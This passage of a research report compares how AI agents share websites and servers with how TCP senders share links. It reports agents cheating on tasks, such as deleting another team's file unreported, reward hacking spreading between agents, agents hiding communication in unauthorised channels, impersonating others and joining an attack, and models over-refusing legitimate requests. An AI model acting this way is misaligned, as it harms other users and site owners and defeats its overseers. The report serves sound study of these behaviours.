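| Model | Plain request | Rules pasted in, with a legal warning | Instruction to ignore the rules |
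|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

When told to ignore a site's rules, Claude refused 99.7 per cent of requests for prohibited pages, but it also refused 98.5 per cent of requests for sites that had no such prohibition, so the wording of the instruction seems to have triggered the refusals. The plain request is closest to a default, and almost every agent given it fetched the page. Imperial and colleagues compared the agents with 180 people and found that the people complied at similar rates. However, they counted fetching a single page as a violation, so their results measure obedience to a site's rules and provide little evidence of how much load an agent would place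 on it.

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) retrained an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. This model broke the rules of three simulated environments far more often than a copy retrained on good examples, although none of the training examples concerned those environments. A firm that adapts an open model could therefore unintentionally remove the restraint its supplier trained into it.

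### How much suppliers differ

The choice of model can still make a large difference. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one, an agent had to free up space in a cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

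| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise; the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the highest and lowest figures is far too wide to be due to chance.

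Google's models have scores ranging from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent on Gray Swan's cheating scenarios, and Anthropic's Opus line fell from 14.1 to 4.1 per cent between two versions. A supplier's name is therefore a weak guide to how its agents behave, and one release can change the behaviour of many customers' agents at once. Linux's default congestion control algorithm also changed, but each default reduced its sending rate when packets were lost. Gray Swan's scenarios cover many kinds of cheating, so a low score doesn't guarantee that an agent would send fewer requests to an overloaded server.

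### The robots.txt convention

Automated clients have had their own voluntary convention since 1994, when Martijn Koster proposed that websites publish a file called robots.txt. The file names particular clients and lists the parts of the site they may or may not fetch. The IETF made it a standard in September 2022 as RFC 9309, which states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A server normally sends the page to a client that ignores the rules, just as a router forwards packets from a sender that never backs off.

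Unlike congestion control, the convention covers where a client may go but not how fast. Some sites add a "crawl delay", a minimum time between requests, but this is not part of the standard.

Koster had bulk crawlers in mind, programs that collect large numbers of pages for a search index or, more recently, for training AI models. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested whether bots complied with robots.txt on a university's websites. The researchers changed the files over several weeks and tracked bots' responses in the server logs. One version asked for a delay between requests, another restricted bots to part of the site and a third barred them altogether. The study scored compliance, with 1 meaning full compliance.

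| Bot | Operator promised to comply | Delay | Part of site only | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
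| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Four of the five bots whose operators had promised to comply obeyed a complete ban, but Apple's did not. The delay scores are harder to interpret, because a bot that seldom visits will leave long gaps between requests even if it ignores the requested delay. The study also identified bots by the names they reported, so it could have attributed an impostor's requests to a company or missed a crawler that posed as a browser.

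ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, rather than crawling in bulk. OpenAI has since argued that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to it because a human starts each request. When Chen and colleagues tested it in late 2026, it never requested the robots.txt file, and as far as they could tell, xAI's fetcher didn't either. Anthropic says that all its bots respect the convention, and its fetcher had downloaded the file within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. The researchers' sites allowed every bot to visit every page, so the test could not show which fetchers would obey a ban.

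OpenAI's argument is reasonable, since a web browser doesn't consult robots.txt either. But a browser shows the page to the person who asked for it. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI service passes the page to software and may use its copy to answer other people, which makes it partly a crawler. The publisher loses visitors whether the service is treated as a browser or a crawler.

The same argument was central to a public dispute in August 2025. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using undeclared names and switching between networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. Perplexity replied that it fetched pages in response to users' questions, which it did not regard as crawling, and that Cloudflare had mistaken the traffic of BrowserBase, an outside browser service, for Perplexity's. Cloudflare sells tools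 for controlling bots, so it had a commercial interest in the accusation, but it could also act on it. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the traffic it had identified, which no one in a similar position ever did to an aggressive TCP sender.

To update the convention, the IETF set up a working group called AIPREF in early 2025. The group's task was to agree on a vocabulary for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, and on ways to attach these preferences to a page or a robots.txt file. It planned to finish by August 2025 but was still debating the vocabulary at the end of that year. Its charter excludes enforcement, and its work concerns how content is used after a client fetches it, so even a successful standard would do little about load. Chen and colleagues write that, as of November 2026, no rule covered what an AI search agent as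 a whole should do.

TCP's designers agreed on the main rule before most of its users arrived. Suppliers of agents that act for a user still disagree about whether the old rule applies, and OpenAI moved away from it within about a year and a half.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents may also take their norms from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could never pass. Agents could report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

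When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. If the record held only honest work, 4 per cent cheated. If it included a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent did.

Catching cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer that Vaid added approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. After a cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

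In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

Engineers' norms, such as the limit on browser connections, changed much more slowly. If an agent can read that a teammate got its data sooner by ignoring a server's request to wait, a population might stop honoring such requests within a few rounds. But the temptation to cheat would be smaller than in Vaid's experiments, where honest code always failed, because an agent that waits for a busy server usually gets its page in the end.

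Suppliers also matter in AI agent populations. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every version or task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

### Getting agents to enforce a norm

Ye and Steinhardt tested whether agents could police one another. One of their three environments is a fishery, in which 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds at most 3,000 fish. In each round an agent may catch up to 100. The stock then grows by

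growth = 0.3 × P × (1 − P/3000)

where P is the number of fish left, and the fishery closes for good if P falls below 100. Growth is fastest at 1,500 fish, when it adds 225 per round, so 20 agents could take about 11 each indefinitely. If all of them took 100, the lake would be empty after two rounds.

The agents had guidelines that called for sustainable fishing, and they could report each other for breaking them. Half of each population consisted of bad actors. Some were the retrained models, and the rest had instructions to win at all costs, in some cases with encouragement to misuse the reports. Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling a report:

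- remove any agent that another reports
- have a small AI model check the report first
- check it, and remove the reporter if the report is false
- give each reporter a reputation, and check only when the reports against an agent carry enough weight
- do the same, but make each further false report cost more reputation than the last

They scored each method by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing agents that had followed the rules. A method that picked its targets at random would score 1. These are the results for the fishery:

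| Method | Retrained bad actors | Bad actors told to win at all costs | Bad actors told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| Reputation | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Reputation with rising penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

The simplest method worked well against the retrained agents. Their reports were mostly accurate, presumably because overfishing by others hurt them too. Agents told to win at all costs reported everyone, and the fishery ended within three rounds because it lost most of its members. Across all three environments, reputation with rising penalties was the most dependable method, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons.

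That method calculates a reporter's reputation as

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of reports that proved true, f is the number that proved false and k sets the severity. With k at 3, the penalties rise quickly:

| False reports | Reputation | True reports needed to get back to 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 36 |

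This resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting commons. The fishery has the monitoring that the Internet lacks, since every agent sees what the others caught, while a website's users cannot see who is overloading it. The fishery also has an authority that can expel an agent permanently. Reid and colleagues distinguish such settings from "open environments", where agents meet over public infrastructure and no central body governs them. The scores measure whether a method removed the right agents, not whether the threat of removal made the others fish less.

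### Who has a reputation to lose

Reputation can restrain an agent only if others can trace its conduct to the agent itself, the operator who gave it instructions or the supplier of its software. A website can usually identify a client only by its User-Agent header, a line of text in which the client gives its name. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers give the supplier's product name but no information about the user. xAI's fetcher gives the name of an ordinary browser and sends its requests from more than a thousand networks. Chen and colleagues could recognise it only because they had given each service a web address containing a different tag.

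*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) and *FP-Agent* (2026) both pursue fingerprinting, which means trying to identify agents by their technical and behavioural traces. Clients can also sign their requests. In Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare supports, the company running a client creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The client signs each request with the secret key and includes an expiry time. The website checks the signature with the public key, so an impostor can't pass as the client just by copying its name.

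A valid signature proves who holds the key, often the supplier or a hosting company. It does not prove good behaviour and need not reveal the operator. That is a serious gap, because Imperial and colleagues found that the operator's wording could reduce the same model's compliance from about 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

Firms may also prefer not to identify their agents, since websites can use that information to block them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large network's default settings for new domains now block bots it classifies as agents on pages that carry advertising. The paper also describes a retailer's lawsuit against the developer of a shopping agent that did not identify itself. The retailer won a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court vacated it in August 2026.

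Agents can also create identities for themselves. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) examines two incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents found unauthorised ways to communicate. In the first, they edited a disused wiki under more than 3,700 names, and nobody can tell how many agents used them. In the second, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared software cache. Some impersonated others until a number of them began to sign their messages, which let agents check whom they were dealing with. Reliable identities can help a group cooperate for bad ends as well as good ones, and about 700 agents in that group also took part in an attack on another organisation's systems.

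A bad reputation matters less when an agent can easily take a new identity. In Ye and Steinhardt's scheme, an agent with three false reports needs 36 true ones to recover its standing. If it could return under a new name, it would start again at 0.67. Their simulation doesn't allow this, but on the open web a new key costs nothing and a new web address to publish it on costs a few dollars. A large supplier can't change its name as easily, so reputation should restrain OpenAI or Google more than a small operator running an open model.

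Websites can make a fresh identity less useful by allowing unknown clients only a few requests and raising the limit as they behave well. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that distrust of newcomers is a natural result of pseudonyms being easy to replace, and that this distrust hurts honest newcomers. It would be a heavy burden on agents acting for a user, because many of them need one page from a site they will never visit again and have no time to earn its trust.

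## Costs and gains when AI agents overuse a shared resource

Two incentives helped restrain Internet senders. A sender that flooded a full access link slowed its own user's traffic, and one that was only slightly more aggressive often gained little. If both incentives applied to AI agents, operators would have reason to restrain them even without good defaults or strong norms. Whether they do depends largely on who is harmed when a service gets more requests than it can handle.

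### Who pays for the extra load

| Shared resource | Who pays for overuse | Does the cost deter the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator's own request quota or token bill | The operator | Yes |
| A service that one firm's agents share | Often another team in the firm | Partly |
| Model capacity that a supplier's customers share | Mostly other customers | Weakly |
| Public websites, package registries and code hosts | Strangers and whoever funds the service | Hardly |

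Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, a unit of text a few characters long, and limit each customer's requests per minute. Suppose an operator runs ten agents under a limit of 100 requests a minute. If one agent makes 60, the other nine have about four each. The operator loses its own work, just as a household's upload can disrupt its own calls. Token charges discourage some retries more than others. When a model decides to retry, it must first process the error message, which uses tokens the operator pays for. An automatic retry by the client library costs the operator almost nothing.

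Inside one firm, the team that causes an overload may not be the one that suffers. In November 2025, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside code that projects rely on, hit a request limit at GitHub's own package registry. GitHub (2025) reports that about 57 per cent of Dependabot's jobs missed their target during an incident that lasted just over two hours. GitHub controlled both the tool and the limit, so it solved the problem by slowing the tool and raising the limit. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance. Dependabot is ordinary automation, but a firm running AI agents would have the same reason to act, provided that someone can see total use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, notes in its slides that big companies often cannot see this total, and that several teams may collect the same data.

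Customers of the same supplier can also compete for limited capacity. On 10 February 2026, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot could not serve all the requests for one popular model. For 86 minutes, about half the users of the affected editor saw agents fail partway through their work, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026). GitHub had set the model's limit too low for the demand, and a customer who cut back would mostly have freed capacity for others.

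Overuse by AI agents most clearly harms strangers at public package registries, which distribute open-source software for free. Eclipse Foundation's *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting* estimates that one developer directing dozens of agents can generate as much load as twenty or more ordinary users. These registries together will serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*, and the donations they receive do not grow with demand.

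Heavy automated use is older than AI agents. Brian Fox, whose company Sonatype runs the Java registry Maven Central, told the podcast Open Source Security (2025) that less than 1 per cent of Internet addresses drove more than 80 per cent of the registry's traffic. On average, each of those addresses sent about 400 times as much as each of the rest. Fox compared this to overgrazing. Registry operators wrote in a joint statement, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), that their services "rely on goodwill rather than mechanisms that align responsibility with usage" (quoted in IT Brew, 2025).

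Wikipedia's parent, the Wikimedia Foundation, has a similar problem. *Mining the commons* reports that the foundation's bandwidth use for multimedia downloads has risen by 50 per cent since January 2024, and that bots account for 65 per cent of the foundation's most resource-intensive traffic.

These services can restrict heavy users or charge them for the load they create. Maven Central introduced rate limits, Open VSX is moving to different limits for different kinds of user, and the Wikimedia Foundation has sold paid access to Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A website can do this more easily than an Internet router could police congestion control, because the website receives every request and can refuse it. But it still needs to recognise a client that returns under another name.

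### What an agent gains by asking for more

The gain from overuse depends on how long an agent spends waiting. Suppose a task requires 60 web pages and the model takes five seconds to process each one. If each page arrives in one second, the task takes six minutes, and halving the wait saves 30 seconds, or 8 per cent. If the site is overloaded and each page takes a minute to arrive, the task takes 65 minutes, and halving the wait saves 30 minutes, or 46 per cent.

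An agent therefore gains most from keeping up its requests when the service is most overloaded. TCP senders also gain from not backing off only when others compete for the link, but the effort of switching to more aggressive software may have outweighed that gain. An agent that can write its own client avoids much of that effort.

Competition for these services is also growing. The bot-protection company DataDome measured a 41.5 per cent rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*).

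### How retries multiply load

An agent can overload a service without trying to gain anything, simply by repeating requests that fail. If every call fails, a client that retries three times sends four requests instead of one. Software often has several layers, each with its own retries. If L layers each retry r times, then

requests sent = (1 + r)^L

If three layers each retry a failing request three times, one intended request becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. An agent can easily have three layers, since the client library, the tool that calls it and the model may each retry. Even with two retries per layer, one request becomes 27.

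Retries also make a small overload much larger. Suppose a server completes as many requests as its capacity allows and rejects the rest at random, and each client makes up to four attempts. Let D be the rate of new requests as a multiple of the server's capacity, and f the fraction of attempts that fail. A request is lost only if all four attempts fail, so the server completes requests at D(1 − f⁴) times its capacity. In a lasting overload the server runs at capacity, so D(1 − f⁴) = 1. Solving for f gives the total traffic, which is 1/(1 − f) times capacity.

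| New requests, as a multiple of capacity | Total traffic with three retries | Requests that eventually succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.5 | 99% |
| 1.10 | 2.2 | 91% |
| 1.50 | 4.2 | 67% |

The same proportion of requests would succeed without retries, because the server cannot exceed its capacity. Retries change only who gets served and how much traffic the server rejects. If rejecting a request takes server time, the server completes fewer requests, which is how congestion collapse begins.

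### GitHub's outage of 17 August 2026

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, suffered this kind of amplification in the summer of 2026. In April, GitHub (2026) named AI agents as the main driver of its growth and said it was planning for 30 times its existing scale, up from an earlier target of ten times. By August, monthly commits (saved changes to code) had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion.

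On 17 August, traffic reached a new peak at one data centre. Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code* explains that a helper program reached its limit on simultaneous connections. GitHub's automatic scaling did not add copies of the program because it monitored the capacity of the main service instead. The overload spread to the machines that distribute incoming traffic, and users could no longer log in reliably. The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

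Retries prolonged the GitHub outage. Copilot needs a token, a kind of temporary pass, to confirm who is using it. The newsletter Main Branch reports that a bug in Microsoft's editor VS Code turned each failed token request into many more. Requests rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub recovered soon after 16:36 UTC, but the token service took until 21:02. According to GitHub's availability report for August (GitHub, 2026), engineers had to block the repeated requests and let traffic back in gradually.

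GitHub does not say how much of the peak came from agents, and the retry loop was a fault in ordinary software, not a decision by an AI model. Microsoft owns both the editor and GitHub, so the fault hurt the company that made it. Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to fix the bug, but that had not led anyone to find it beforehand. Jim Gettys similarly overlooked the damage his uploads did to his own connection.

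After the outage, GitHub began to apply consistent retry limits, varied timeouts and retry budgets, which cap a client's total retries. A budget of one retry for every ten new requests, for example, limits the extra load from retries to 10 per cent. Nine days later, a burst of events overwhelmed one of its databases. Staff had to throttle incoming work by hand, and at first they set the throttles too high. GitHub now plans an automatic circuit breaker to slow incoming work at the first signs of stress.

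### Why identical agents need random delays

The usual remedy for a brief overload is exponential backoff with random jitter. Backoff doubles a client's maximum wait after each failure, and jitter makes the client wait a random time between zero and that maximum.

Suppose 1,000 agents contact a server at the same moment. The server can handle 100 requests a second and immediately rejects the rest. The table shows how many agents are still waiting after each retry, treating each round of waiting as separate.

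| Maximum wait | Still waiting, without jitter | Still waiting, with jitter |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 900 | 900 |
| 1 second | 800 | 800 |
| 2 seconds | 700 | 600 |
| 4 seconds | 600 | 200 |
| 8 seconds | 500 | 0 |

Without jitter, the agents retry together every time, and the server is idle between bursts. Serving them all would take more than eight minutes, compared with about 15 seconds with jitter. If new requests keep exceeding capacity, backoff only postpones the load, and the earlier figures for total traffic still apply. Resolving that overload requires fewer requests or more capacity.

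AI agents are especially likely to make the same choice at the same time when they run the same model with the same instructions. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) observed this in groups of 16 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each agent had one job to complete before a deadline and could send it to server A, which handled six jobs per round, or server B, which handled two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups.

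The agents completed 14 jobs in three rounds, although the two servers together could have finished all 16 in two. When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried server A again, and the agents finished the jobs sooner.

### Capacity that agents left unused

Ezaki and colleagues mainly studied what happens when capacity grows and the agents' information is out of date. They had server A fail and then recover while the status report still listed it as unavailable. In one set of tests, OpenAI's Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions made without instructions explaining that it could recover. Luna tried A in 58 per cent of decisions and Haiku in 99 per cent when the instructions included 69 more words explaining this and the report timestamped each server's capacity separately.

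The researchers then showed agents a record of a successful request to A. Nine jobs remained with one round left, in which A could complete six jobs and B two. With perfect coordination, the group could finish eight. If each agent chose A independently with the same probability, the group could finish at most 7.40 jobs on average, by choosing A about 74 per cent of the time. Some agents also received a private random number, with no instructions on how to use it.

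| Model | Jobs completed with the success record | With a private random number as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.04 | Nearly all still chose A |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | Nearly all still chose A |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.88 | 7.42 |

Four models sent nearly every job to server A and left server B idle. Gemini used both servers but sent too many jobs to B, the smaller one. Opus did worse when requests included the number because it refused a third of them.

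The real groups did worse than fully informed selfish agents would have, so selfishness does not explain these results. If all nine agents choose A, each has a two-in-three chance of success, while any one that switched to B would be certain to succeed. Fully informed agents that cared only about their own jobs would choose A about 81 per cent of the time and together complete 7.29 jobs on average. Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents remained did not solve the problem.

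A further test showed why the random numbers helped. The researchers arranged the same set of numbers in two ways, giving the nine members of each group either the same number or different ones. Sol's groups completed 5.12 jobs with the same number and 7.25 with different ones, although the overall share of requests to A barely changed. Gemini's groups completed 5.50 and 7.25, respectively. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a reason to act differently, much as jitter makes clients retry at different times.

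Acting alike did no harm when there was enough capacity. Haiku still sent every job to A when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was a second round to finish them, and it lost nothing.

### Deciding whether to make a request

Neil Johnson's group at George Washington University has studied a simpler choice, in which an agent either requests one unit of a limited resource or holds back in each round. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, each with three or four agents. An agent scored a point if it made a request and demand was within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise, it lost a point.

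The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All are old by the standards of late 2026. In the baseline, each agent randomly requests the resource with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents. With four agents and two units, the probability is one half.

| Four agents, two units | Rounds with too many requests |
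|---|---|
| Fair coin | 31% |
| Smaller models | 54% |
| Larger models | 72.5% |

Both groups did worse than the coin, but it is a demanding standard, because the scoring rewards agents for making more requests than a coin would. Suppose each agent makes a request with probability p. A request scores if at most one of the other three agents makes one too, and holding back scores only if all three do. These chances are equal when

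(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which gives p ≈ 0.65. At that Nash equilibrium, demand exceeds capacity in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to what self-interested players would do under these rules, and only the larger ones were clearly worse.

The difference between larger and smaller models is less certain because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how much randomness they added. Personality alone made a large difference. With three agents and one unit, groups of larger models exceeded capacity in 25 per cent of rounds when the instructions described them as cautious, and in 89 per cent when the instructions described them as optimistic.

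Another figure in the paper is also hard to reconcile with the result for larger models. The paper places 19 of 20 larger-model agents from four-agent runs in a group whose members contributed to an overload in only 21 per cent of rounds, on average. If overloads occurred in 72.5 per cent of rounds in those runs, the average agent must have contributed in at least 54 per cent, because each overload needs requests from at least three of the four agents.

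Their explanation of why similar agents cause trouble does not depend on these figures. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

When 100 agents each make a request in half of all rounds, demand averages 50 requests per round. If they choose independently, demand exceeds 60 in about 2 per cent of rounds. A correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' choices raises that to roughly 26 per cent, on a normal approximation. A service might therefore need much more spare capacity for many copies of one model than for the same number of unrelated clients.

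### When more sophisticated groups did better

In a second study, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that the effect of sophistication depended on the ratio of capacity to population. Sophistication meant using different models in one group, letting agents adjust their behaviour after each round, and letting them form factions, not using larger or more capable models. The seven agents used small, old language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters.

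Each model received recent demand figures and predicted the next one. Separate code calculated the probability the model assigned to demand fitting within capacity, then used it to decide at random whether the agent would make a request. If that probability was 80 per cent, an agent that fully trusted the prediction would make a request 80 per cent of the time, and one that fully distrusted it would make a request 20 per cent of the time.

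When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, deciding by a weighted coin flip caused fewer overloads than the sophisticated groups did. With one unit for seven agents, coin flipping exceeds capacity in 26 per cent of rounds, compared with 91.5 per cent for groups with factions. With more than about 0.6 units per agent, the sophisticated groups had almost no overloads, whereas coin flipping exceeds capacity in 34 per cent of rounds with six units for seven agents.

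However, the good results when capacity is plentiful are partly due to unused capacity. In groups with factions, average demand stayed at three or four units even when more were available. Coin flipping causes more overloads in these conditions because it uses more of the capacity.

Johnson also reports that some individuals won 84 per cent of rounds during the worst shortages. But at most one agent could obtain the single unit, and only in the 8.5 per cent of rounds without an overload. Nearly all those wins must have come from holding back while others caused an overload, so they are not evidence that aggressive agents got more of the resource.

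### Shared stocks that can run out

An older line of experiments uses resources that agents can exhaust. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, has AI agents share a fishery, share a pasture or control pollution. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that all but a small fraction of the models tested in GovSim did not sustain the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds that larger closed models survived more often.

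*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a game in which agents harvest a shared stock that starts at up to 100 units. Whatever remains after each round's harvest doubles, up to a maximum of 100. The stock collapses if it falls below five units, and a game lasts at most 12 rounds. Five agents that each take ten units per round can continue for all 12 rounds and collect 120 units each. If one takes 15 while the others still take ten, the stock runs out in the fourth round and the greedy agent collects at most 60.

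GovSim tests foresight more than resistance to temptation, since an agent that cheats alone usually ends up worse off. A server is different because heavy use today does not reduce its capacity tomorrow, and unused capacity is lost. The experiments with fixed capacity are therefore the better comparison for websites and code hosts.

Studies that followed GovSim look more closely at how groups govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote rules for their fishery as short computer programs and voted on them. In the hardest version, the fishery could not support all five. The agents readily drafted rules to remove a member but almost never passed them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gave four agents a renewable energy reserve and compared their use with that of an ideal planner, to check whether a sustainable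 plan was possible. Its subtitle describes the overuse as self-defeating and a failure of coordination.

### Why TCP senders share capacity better

TCP senders are also nearly identical, yet they can share a link without random numbers. Suppose two flows have windows of 20 and 4 packets on a path with room for 24. Both lose a packet and halve their windows, to 10 and 2. Each then adds one packet per round trip until the path is full again, at 16 and 8. After the next loss and recovery they reach 14 and 10, then 13 and 11. Each loss halves the gap because the larger flow cuts its window by more, while both grow back by the same amount.

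This works because a sender can reduce its rate gradually and gets new information every round trip. In the experiments with fixed capacity, an agent had to send its whole request or nothing. Those in the two-server study also had at most four rounds to adjust. More rounds may not be enough, since none of the 154 agents in Mori and Johnson's experiments settled into a pattern like the random baseline's. Engineers wrote the rule that Internet senders follow and spent decades revising it, so the senders did not discover it by playing the game either.

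The experiments also don't include anything like an access link, where a customer who sends too much suffers much of the resulting congestion. They show that agents can waste capacity or overload a service even when no agent benefits. They provide much less evidence of what agents would do if overuse clearly benefited them.

The right remedy depends on why agents overuse the resource. A price or a quota can deter an operator that gains from overuse, but neither determines which of nine identical agents should use the other server. Those agents need differing instructions, random delays, or a scheduler that assigns the jobs. An agent with hundreds of requests could also slow down gradually, as a TCP sender does, but none of the fixed-capacity experiments gave agents that choice.
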